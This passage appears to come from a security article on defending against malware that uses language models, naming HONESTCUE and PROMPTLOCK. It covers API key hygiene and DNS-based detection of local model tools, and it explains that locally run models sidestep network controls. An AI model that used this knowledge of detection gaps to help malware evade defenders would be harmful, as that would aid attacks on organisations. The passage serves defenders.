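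Protecting those keys is worthwhile even without a central server. Organisations can keep them out of programs they distribute, give each application its own key, set spending limits and replace keys that may have leaked. Separate keys make it easier to revoke one without disabling everything else, although replacing a key can still interrupt the application that uses it. These steps make it harder for attackers to run malware at the organisation's expense, but they don't stop HONESTCUE from running on the organisation's own computers if it arrives with somebody else's key.

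All of the network controls are less useful when the model runs locally, as PROMPTLOCK's did, because the malware no longer has to contact a commercial API. Detection Wiki's *Event ID 22* describes a rule for tools such as Ollama and LM Studio, which still look up outside addresses to download models and updates. These lookups can show that someone has installed a local model, but not what prompts a program sends it. Defenders would then have to rely on what the malware does with the reply, such as starting a compiler, downloading a file or running a new program.
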